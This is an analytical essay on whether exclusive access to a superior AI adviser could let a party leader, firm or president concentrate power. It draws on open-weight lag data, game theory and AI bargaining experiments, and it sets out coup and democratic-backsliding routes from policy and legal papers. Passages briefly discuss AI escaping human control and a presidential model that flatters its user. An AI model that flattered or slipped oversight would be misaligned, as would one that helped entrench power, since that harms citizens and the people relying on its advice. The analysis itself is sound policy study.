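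These restrictions were meant to keep the models from helping people break into computers, not to hoard strategic advice. Developers soon found ways to withhold help with hacking while leaving the models' other abilities available. According to the guide at mythos.one, the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. The public version declines dangerous requests about hacking and the life sciences, or passes them to a weaker model. A member of the public should therefore get the same help as a vetted organization on most questions of political strategy.

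Still, the government could use its power to choose trusted partners for partisan ends. The Center for American Progress article describes a scenario in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turns down its Democratic counterpart. The executive order mentions conditions on how the government may use the models it sees early, but while the framework stays secret, the opposition can't check whether those conditions forbid officials to ask a model about an election. Just Security, a law and policy site, warned that the order could empower the industry and the White House together. Companies that depend on the government's approval may not want to refuse it a favor.

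The head start would be fairly short. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Fable 5.1 on September 1. On that schedule, an official who got each model 30 days early would be ahead of Anthropic's customers about a third of the time. An Anthropic executive with the same head start might be no better off than a customer of OpenAI, because the leading companies are so close in capability. The government wouldn't have this problem if every leading developer joined the framework, since it would see each of their new models first.

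### Sales, rivals and free copies

Developers have a strong reason to share their models because customers pay for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August. A company that reserved its best model for one favored politician would risk losing customers to a competitor. But competition only forces a developer to roughly match what its rivals offer, so a developer with a large lead could sell its second-best model and withhold the best.

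Open-weight models spread access further because nobody can take them back. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The Commerce Department could make Fable 5 unavailable overnight, but it couldn't do that to an open-weight model stored on thousands of computers around the world. An opposition party wouldn't need its own data center to use such a model, since it could pay another company to run it.

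Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found the first day a public closed model had matched it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average lag for general capability and Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag in hacking and other computer security skills.

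| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), December 3 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best US model (Amazon Ergo), December 3 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, Epoch AI's average | about 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, best model (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

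The lag depends on the skill, and nobody has measured it for strategic advice. These figures start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If insiders get a model two months before the public, as Glasswing's members did, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after the public release, a party that relies on open weights is five months behind the insiders.

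It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla calculated that the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if both trends continued, the open ones would catch up in about eleven months. In Raschka's figures, the lag doesn't shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

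Governments could also slow the spread by restricting open-weight models. In August, Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* that American officials were considering restrictions. Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would not remove the models people have already downloaded, but these would fall further behind with every new closed release.

Followers can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard for calling distillation by Chinese labs a "malicious attack" while accepting American labs' training on the world's writing as fair use. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can question, so followers could not use it to copy an adviser that its developer kept entirely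 to itself.

### How fast a lead wears off

Falling prices erode exclusivity even if nobody leaks or copies the model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in early 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

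Suppose the party leader spends $360,000 a month on AI advice about the court, and the opposition can afford only $100,000. If prices fall 13-fold per year, the cost of the same advice after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = $360,000 / 13^(*t*/12).

After six months the price has fallen by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13) to $100,000, which the opposition can afford. The advice costs about $28,000 after a year and about $2,100 after two years.

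The real decline could be faster or slower. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability falls 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Over six months, these rates would cut the leader's bill by a factor of 8.7 or 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold per year, or a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over six months. The price of advice may also fall more slowly than the price of exam answers. A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article noted that open-ended work involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and that these costs probably fall more slowly.

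More importantly, the opposition can't buy access to a model that nobody sells. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices may fall so fast at first because companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors match it. If the leader's adviser is a secret model with no competitors, the price to outsiders doesn't fall until another developer builds something as good.

By December, when the opposition can afford the June adviser, the leader can spend the same $360,000 on a better one. If both sides keep improving at the same speed, the opposition never catches up, and the gap in capability is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the lag.

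In Raschka's scores, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, about what the best closed model had scored three months before. The frontier was advancing by about 10 points a month, and a party using Kimi was 31 points behind. If AI-driven research tripled that rate and the lag remained three months, that party would be about 93 points behind. Open-weight developers would have to cut the lag to one month to keep the gap at 31 points.

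## How much does a better adviser help against a rival with a worse one?

We can't predict how many contests a party would lose just by knowing that its model lags by three months, or 31 index points. A small gap in the quality of advice is enough to win some contests, but even a huge gap makes no difference in others.

### When cleverness earns nothing

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the weaker player doesn't choose at all but tosses the coin. If the stronger player picks heads with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

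½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½,

whatever *p* is. A genius wins half the rounds, and so does a child.

Parts of politics work like this. Suppose the party leader wants to slip a change to the appointment of judges into either a justice bill or a budget bill. Both are long, and the opposition has only enough lawyers to read one closely before the vote. If the opposition tosses a coin to decide which one to read, it catches the change half the time, however good the leader's adviser is. If it instead reads the justice bill 70% of the time out of habit, an adviser that has noticed this will put the change in the budget bill, where it gets through 70% of the time.

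Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with a finite number of strategies, each side has a way of playing, possibly a random one, that guarantees it a certain average result against any opponent. This result, called the value of the game, is an even split in matching pennies.

A player can know that a safe strategy exists without knowing what it is. Chess has one too, but the game is far too large for anyone to work it out, so the better player usually wins. The leader's adviser might also find a third bill that the opposition had not thought of, or suggest holding the vote the day before a holiday. Better reasoning therefore helps when the game is too complex to solve or the other side makes mistakes, and a fight over a constitutional court usually involves both.

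### How much stronger does a player have to be?

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, answered this question for very simple players. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move helps determine its next state. A machine with more states can follow a more complicated strategy. Each player picks one machine, possibly at random, and the two machines then repeat a zero-sum game forever. Each player tries to get the highest average score per round.

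According to the abstract of the 1993 journal version, when the sizes of both players' automata go to infinity together, the value of the repeated game converges to the value of a single round. This remains true even if one player's size is a polynomial of the other's. For example, one player might have *n* states and the other *n*³. The larger machine still gains almost nothing once *n* is big enough. More precisely, if the smaller machine has *n* states and the larger has *Q*(*n*), the advantage vanishes whenever

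ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0.

The condition fails if *Q*(*n*) grows exponentially. Ben-Porath showed that a large enough machine can then hold the smaller player to the best score that player could guarantee without randomizing. In matching pennies, the smaller player loses every round after some point. A more complicated strategy therefore helps only if it is much more complicated than the rival's.

In the proof, the smaller player defends itself by writing down *n* random moves and repeating the list forever. In matching pennies there are 2^*n* possible lists, and the larger machine needs an exponential number of states to tell them apart. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, showed that about 2^*n* states times a polynomial are enough to beat every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that roughly 2^*n* are necessary. Ben-Porath's method required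 *n*^(2*n*+2) × 2^*n* states. Makarov's machine guesses how the opponent will play as long as the opponent keeps losing, plays the winning reply, and switches guesses whenever it loses a round.

This is less reassuring for the weaker side than it looks, because even a small memory allows an enormous number of states. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1,000 states. To beat a repeating list of 1,000 coin tosses, it only has to record the list and play it back, which any phone can do. The opposition would be safe if it tossed a fresh coin before every vote, but not if it followed a schedule that merely looked random, because a rival with good records would eventually learn the schedule.

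The theorems also don't count what the players win or lose in the early rounds, because they average payoffs over endless play. A court fight may have only one round. Ben-Porath also assumed that each player can consider every strategy up to a given size, which sets aside the difficulty of choosing among them, and the leader wants an adviser mostly to help with that choice.

### Skill against resources

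Most struggles also depend on money, staff and votes. A simple way to combine these with skill is to treat the contest as a weighted lottery. If A has resources *R*<sub>A</sub>, B has resources *R*<sub>B</sub>, and A uses each unit *s* times as effectively as B does, A wins with probability

*P* = *sR*<sub>A</sub> / (*sR*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>B</sub>).

When the two are equally skilled, *s* is 1 and A's chance of winning equals A's share of the resources. The odds are even when *sR*<sub>A</sub> equals *R*<sub>B</sub>. An actor with a tenth of all resources therefore needs *s* = 9 for even odds, because its rival has nine times as much.

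| A's share of resources | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 75% | 93% |

A modest gain in skill helps most when the sides are already close. Going from *s* = 1 to *s* = 1.5 adds 4 percentage points for a fringe party with a tenth of the resources, but 10 for one of two equal rivals. If the formula is roughly right, a somewhat better adviser is more dangerous when it serves a government with a narrow majority than when it serves an ambitious outsider, who would need an extraordinary one.

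Nobody has measured *s* for political advice. The formula also assumes that skill makes every resource more effective, but no adviser can make a campaign donation sway a judge who won't meet the donor. A small advantage can also matter more than the formula implies, as in elections where a party with slightly more votes may get the whole government. Raising *sR*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> to the third power, for instance, increases A's chance of winning from 60% to 77% when *s* = 1.5 and both sides have equal resources.

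### What a stronger model earned in a real market

Experiments in which a strong AI model bargains with a weak one provide some evidence on the size of *s*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 company employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

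Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and nobody knew who had which. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

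Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. A seller got $2.68 more per item with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.030), and a buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bicycle, traded between the same two people's agents, sold for $65 when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

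Participants in the market that counted bought and sold an average of 2.7 items each. At that rate, someone with Haiku would have been about $14 worse off than someone with Opus, even without counting missed deals. Because the agents chose their own trading partners, the price differences may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding good opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures therefore don't isolate haggling skill, though this makes little difference to a user.

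The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The difference is easy to miss because a person who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't see the $65 that a better agent would have got. The leader's coalition partner could likewise be satisfied with a worse deal in budget talks.

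Telling an agent to be aggressive didn't help much. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for this. So a weaker party couldn't count on making up for a worse model by telling it to bargain hard.

### How the weaker agents lost

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To measure the effect of a mismatch, they compared pairings of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and three weaker ones on the same 39 negotiations, which every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, the weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When it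 was the buyer, the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less than another copy did. Those sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage, because they still had to cover the cost of the goods.

Much of this came from plain mistakes. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then quoted a price close to it, even if that was above the list price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. An opposition party could avoid errors like these without a brilliant adviser by having a person, or a few lines of ordinary software, check each deal against a limit before anyone signed.

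Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found something similar with newer models. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The least capable of three groups of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did. This suggests that the crudest mistakes, such as accepting a losing contract, may disappear once both sides have a reasonably good model, even if one model remains better.

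Some advantage remains above that level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 65% of the joint profit when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it, an average of about 59%. If we treat this as the result of a contest between sides with equal resources, *s* is 59/41, or about 1.4. That figure is only a rough guide, because dividing a profit isn't the same as winning a fight, but it is far below 9.

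The bargaining position mattered more than the model. Liang and Xu varied how much each side lost when the talks dragged on. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer could wait and the seller couldn't, and about 26% when the positions were reversed, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Switching which model was the seller made a difference of 17 points. A coalition partner that would welcome an early election can therefore hold out against a leader who dreads one, even if the leader has the better AI. But a good adviser would tell the leader to put off negotiating until the partner was the one in a hurry.

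The models did not fully exploit strong positions, either. In negotiations between copies of the same model, they split the profit more evenly than game theory predicted. When the seller was the patient side, buyers got 40% of the profit instead of the predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was the patient side, buyers got 71% instead of 91%.

Results between different companies' models were harder to predict. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other companies' top models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller. Liang and Xu therefore doubt that a more capable model is reliably the better bargainer, which is the lesson many people drew from Project Deal. That pattern held within OpenAI's family of models but not across companies. A party whose model is 31 points behind on a general index might have a better negotiator than its rival, or a much worse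 one.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An adviser could also help by working out what a rival cares about most. The leader might learn that the coalition partner would drop its objections to the court plan in exchange for a railway line. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can use this kind of knowledge. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. Each agent had randomly chosen priorities, and sometimes one or both received a ranked list of the other's.

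The score was 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for an agent's ideal deal. Each version of the test had 100 trials.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller's list helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, which could be chance, but it showed no sign of a gain. The agents understood the lists well enough, and in their written reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. The sellers then used this knowledge to please the buyer without asking for anything valuable in return.

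Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted for it. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the informed agents more often ended without a deal. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. So a leader with a perfect file on the coalition partner might get less out of it than the partner feared, at least if a model like Qwen3 did the negotiating. Models may accommodate too readily because of how companies train them, and companies could train them differently. A human negotiator could also read the file and make the obvious trade.

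### Is the world too unpredictable for a master strategist?

The negotiations in these experiments all ended within minutes or days. Political strategy can take years, and some researchers doubt that superior intelligence helps much over such long periods. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this argument about machines that escape human control, but it applies equally to a leader with a private adviser.

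Barak and Edelman begin with weather forecasting, where elaborate computer models beat simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead. The advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until nothing does better than the historical average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another and small accidents can have large effects. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every week. An adviser whose estimate of the present is a thousand times more accurate than its rival's can then forecast only about ten weeks further ahead, since doubling ten times multiplies the error by 1,024.

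Barak and Edelman also compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An "AI advisor" recommends a decision and explains how it would improve a measurable outcome such as market share. An "AI CEO" picks a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons spread over millions of possible continuations. They find the adviser plausible but see little evidence that such unexplainable strategies would work outside games. They also think a machine with long-term plans should be matched against a group of people who have AI tools for short-term tasks. By the same reasoning, the opposition's human strategists might need only decent AI help to keep up with the leader.

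Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw mental ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. But people become leaders for many reasons, including ambition, charm and the right friends, and a leader who lacks analytical ability can hire people who have it. We can therefore learn little from the Swedish data about what a charming politician could do with the best analyst in the world.

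In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Kapoor and Narayanan use a similar argument to predict that AI won't forecast politics much better than trained people. They also predict that it won't be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions are correct, the leader's adviser would have little advantage over people in two of its most useful skills. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events have already proved these predictions wrong or soon will, but the near tie in forecasting in 2026 is consistent with both views.

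### Small edges, many times over

A slightly better player can still come out ahead in an unpredictable world. Casinos can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but they make money because they have a small advantage on each of thousands of spins a day. Suppose the leader's party wins 55% of its disputes with the opposition, and that the disputes are equally important and don't affect one another. The advantage is barely noticeable in a single dispute, but the party has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 disputes and is almost certain to win most of 1,001.

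An adviser doesn't need to see years ahead to be useful. If forecasts are useless after ten weeks, the leader can ask for a new plan every Monday. A large party makes thousands of small decisions about candidates, advertisements, court filings and committee votes, and an AI that works in minutes could improve each one slightly. A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay raised a different objection, that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan with a large advantage, while skeptics have to show that no such plan exists.

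Small gains can compound quickly. The AI that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi multiplied its money 57,000-fold. A trader who reinvested everything could do the same with about 225 gains of 5% in a row, or roughly one a day for seven months. The AI's actual returns were surely less steady, but they didn't require any astonishing forecast.

It also shows why such gains stop. The AI's owner told Astral Codex Ten that another seven months wouldn't multiply the money by the same amount again, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Political opponents adapt too, so if the leader keeps hiding amendments in budget bills, the opposition will start checking those bills for them.

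Small edges also add up only if the gains are independent and the stakes small. A party that loses 45 of 100 committee votes can carry on, but a leader who loses the fight over the court may also lose the government and the chance to use the adviser on anything else. The edge also has to exist. Astral Codex Ten's best guess in the summer of 2026 was that the top bots were very slightly better than the top humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else. Speed gives the AI more attempts, but they only help if it wins more than it loses. For politics, then, the case for small edges depends on AI judgment continuing to improve, or on rivals being well below the best humans, as many opposition parties are.

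### How far do household goods resemble political power?

The bargaining experiments are decent evidence that a party with a better model would get better terms in ordinary deals, but poor evidence about who would win a fight in which one side tries to remove the other's means of resisting.

In Project Deal, a seller who disliked every offer could keep the snowboard, which limited what a weak agent could lose. An opposition party can't opt out of a new electoral law or a packed court. The participants were also colleagues, and one of them asked Claude to be nice and not to haggle. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. A stronger model might gain far more than 13% where the players can threaten each other, break promises, bring in allies or rewrite the rules. Nobody has tested this with real stakes.

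Other differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate the advantage. The employees let their agents close deals after an interview of less than ten minutes, and one employee ended up buying the same model of snowboard he already owned. Politicians usually read an agreement before they sign it, and their lawyers and opponents read it too. In all of these experiments, AI negotiated with AI. None tested a person with a good adviser against a person with a mediocre one, and a person would probably lose some of the better adviser's advantage when acting on its advice.

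Coalition talks are probably the closest political match. The parties divide budgets and ministries, each knows things the other doesn't, and delay hurts one side more than the other. If the leader's party did 10% better in such talks year after year, it would collect more money and more of the useful ministries, and its partner might never realize why. But a seat on the constitutional court can't be divided in the same way. The partner can refuse to vote for the change whatever it is offered, in which case having a better negotiator doesn't help the leader.

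## How would a firm, a faction or a government turn advice into power?

Many people can keep a leader from turning good advice into power. A chief executive has to get past a board and regulators. A party leader has to win over voters and allies, and a coalition partner may refuse to vote for a plan to change the courts. A president can order millions of officials to act, but some of them may refuse, and courts may overrule the order.

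### A firm

A chief executive with a private adviser would probably first use it to compete in the market. The adviser could work out which competitor can't survive a price cut, which supplier is worth more than its owners realize, or which product rivals would be slowest to copy. The firm can make most of these moves with its own money and staff, and they are usually legal. In *AI as Strategist*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) suggests that if an AI announces that the firm will build a new factory, competitors may believe it more readily than they would a human executive, because they expect the AI to stick to its rules. They might then cancel their own factories. This works only if they know that an AI is in charge, so a chief executive who hides the adviser gives up the benefit.

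A firm that succeeds in the market can spend some of the money it makes on lobbying. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate AI campaign to win over each member of the US Congress, with offers of money and of superhuman help with reelection. A human lobbying firm would struggle to write 535 strategies and revise them daily. The help could be worth more to a legislator than the money, because it might not be available anywhere else. Legislators would still have to worry about bribery laws, journalists and other lobbyists who want their votes. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI may not become much more persuasive than people are.

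A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it relies on managers for much of what it knows about the company. The chief executive could ask the adviser which directors are likely to object to a plan, what would reassure them and when to ask for their approval. The chief executive could ask the same questions about regulators. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short working note, considers the first organization to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If that organization is a company, its chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them, or start to ignore them.

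Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a project run by one government or several. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it looks too powerful. The US government used a mild form of this power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its best public model.

A government takeover would end the chief executive's advantage, but it might hand the adviser to the head of government. Forethought expects the government to step in if a private company reaches AGI first, which would leave the country with a hastily set up government project. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that closer government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. The threat of a takeover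 is also less reassuring if the government depends on the company for its AI systems and much of its tax revenue.

### A party or faction

Suppose a party holds 48 of the 100 seats in parliament, and its leader needs three more votes for the court plan. The leader can ask the adviser which three legislators would be easiest to win over. One may want a hospital in the district, another a cabinet post, and the third may only want the vote to take place after a local election. None of them has to share the leader's wider aims, or even know about them. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects groups with better AI to rely largely on this kind of soft power, turning the public against their opponents and giving other groups what they want in exchange for not interfering.

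The adviser could also help with timing by tracking the polls and the coalition partner's finances and picking the week when an early election would hurt the partner most.

Forethought suggests that AI could be good enough at campaigning to bring its owner landslide victories. Campaigning is the weakest part of the party's route to power, because it has to change how millions of people vote in private while rivals campaign against it. If the campaign fails, the leader may lose office and most of the benefit of having the adviser. Allies can also defect. The legislator who got a hospital and the one who got a cabinet post may compare their deals, and both may decide that they should have asked for more in return for their votes.

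Then there are leaks. If 50 people know the whole plan and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%.

If an AI does most of the strategists' work and only five people know the plan, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, and the 2% chance that each person leaks is only an illustration. Still, a leader who needs fewer strategists can keep a secret more easily. The company that runs the AI may have a record of every question, and the leader can't hide the bill because legislators have to vote on it.

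A faction within a party also risks expulsion by the party's leadership. It could use an adviser to find out which of the leadership's supporters are unhappy, but it has fewer jobs and favors to offer them than the leadership does.

### A head of government

In Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, a sitting head of state takes five steps. An exclusive adviser helps much more with some of them than with others.

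| What the head of state does | What it mainly takes | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts all leading AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gets exclusive personal access | Existing authority | Legislature, courts, AI companies |
| Wins elections by landslides with carefully targeted messages | Advice and persuasion | Voters, rival parties |
| Watches the population and takes selected opponents to court | AI labor, and legal advice on whom to pursue | Judges, prosecutors |
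| Launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers | Hacking | Intelligence services, journalists |
| Dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a new governing body | Public support and obedience | Army, police, courts |

Superhuman advice can't explain the first step, because the head of state doesn't have exclusive access yet and must persuade or overrule everyone who would lose access. The last step assumes the leader has already gained so much influence over public opinion that nobody can mount a serious resistance. A skeptic would ask how the leader gained that influence, which the scenario attributes mostly to perfect messaging.

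Backsliding requires less of the adviser. Forethought expects a leader with exclusive access to look for legal loopholes and remove checks one at a time, with an innocent explanation for each. To get friendlier judges, the party leader might lower the retirement age for all public employees, including judges, and call it a pension reform. The adviser could search thousands of old statutes for similar loopholes and estimate which ones the court would find hardest to close. A good constitutional lawyer could do the same, but more slowly and for fewer statutes. However, the judges would probably notice that they were losing their jobs, and they could object without superhuman advice.

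A leader can also use existing laws more aggressively. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce tax or building rules in full, mainly against opponents.

### An AI-equipped presidency

American legal scholars have worked out this part of the argument in the most detail. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. Under unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and dismiss officials. But one person can't keep track of nearly three million employees, who can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it. Harry Truman predicted that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and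 find that nothing happened.

Rozenshtein, a law professor whom LawAI now also lists as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, thinks AI could remove these practical limits in five ways. Constant AI-driven threats could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated systems could enforce every law, flood the public with personalized propaganda, and carry out secret military operations too quickly for Congress to react. AI could also give the president central control over the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein argues that all of this is possible with the technology of 2025 or the next few years.

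The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so prosecutors have to choose their cases. If AI could detect every visa overstay and every tax error, they would no longer have to choose. Rozenshtein imagines a president who enforces the law against everyone, and suggests that courts might approve because the system treats people consistently. A president who wanted more power would probably prefer to list everyone's violations and act on only some of them. The Supreme Court presumes that judges can't review a decision not to enforce the law, so favors for the president's friends would be hard to challenge. The president would use the strategic adviser to pick targets whose prosecution would frighten other critics and still look routine.

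A president could use what Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT" to control the bureaucracy. The model would be trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would check their decisions with it, and the White House would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct the mistakes. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model would give guidance on every wetlands permit and organic food label. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, tried something much cruder in 2025, when it asked federal employees what they had achieved that week and set up AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein later said it was unclear how far this effort got.

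In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith said that President Trump's preferences are unstable, so a model might have nothing reliable to learn. He added that officials who argue with one another turn up facts the president never knew, and he was very skeptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that total control was unlikely that soon, but said the government could already score every asylum application according to the president's wishes. He argued that the model would only have to follow those wishes better than human officials do, and that even a 10% increase in a president's power would be a very big change.

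Rozenshtein also conceded that the model would be least useful for the most prominent decisions, because the president's close aides already have a fair idea of what the president wants. Minor officials would use it to find out what the president wants, which is almost the opposite of a president using a strategic adviser to decide what to do.

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) comes closer to the worry about exclusive advice. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes a model inside the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and suggests courses of action. The president might use a single interface to consult separate AI agents for defense, diplomacy and finance. DiNapoli calls such a model inevitable because chief executives and federal agencies already use AI, and a president without it would fall behind them.

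That is a good reason to expect a president to have an AI adviser, but not to expect it to reason better than anyone else's. Its main advantage would be classified information that no rival's adviser can read. But that information can be wrong or incomplete. DiNapoli thinks AI could have helped President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but notes that the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and didn't know that nuclear-armed missiles had already arrived. An AI that relied on the same reports might have made the same mistakes.

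The law would do little to restrict a model like this. Most rules on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says the president need not follow. The president couldn't use the model for unconstitutional surveillance or let it decide whether to sign a bill, and might have to preserve some of its records. Congress could attach conditions to its funding. None of these limits would obviously stop a president from asking how to weaken a court. Flattery might be a bigger obstacle, since DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters the president could create an echo chamber. A leader whose model praises every version of a plan to weaken a court has no advantage over a rival who gets accurate advice.

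*The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), a post on the blog Point of Order, quotes a legal scholar, Prakash, who argued that a properly understood unitary executive "has little bark or bite" because the Constitution still constrains the president. The post argues in reply that a constitution can't constrain anyone by itself. Either presidents restrain themselves, which they have rarely done, or some other institution has to restrain them.

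Courts and Congress may find it harder to oversee government as it becomes more technical. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026) argues that technological change has been forcing federal agencies to become more sophisticated since 1887, and that courts and Congress understand them less as a result. The law has responded by checking whether agencies follow the right procedures and paying less attention to whether their decisions make sense. An agency with a good AI adviser would be very good at following procedures, so it could pass these checks even when its decisions made little sense.

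### Are good plans worth much on their own?

A natural objection to all of these routes is that advice is easier to get than the means to act on it. To pack the court, the party leader needs money, loyal people in the right offices, private information about judges and legislators, and enough support to pass a law. An adviser can help the leader use these resources better, but it doesn't supply them.

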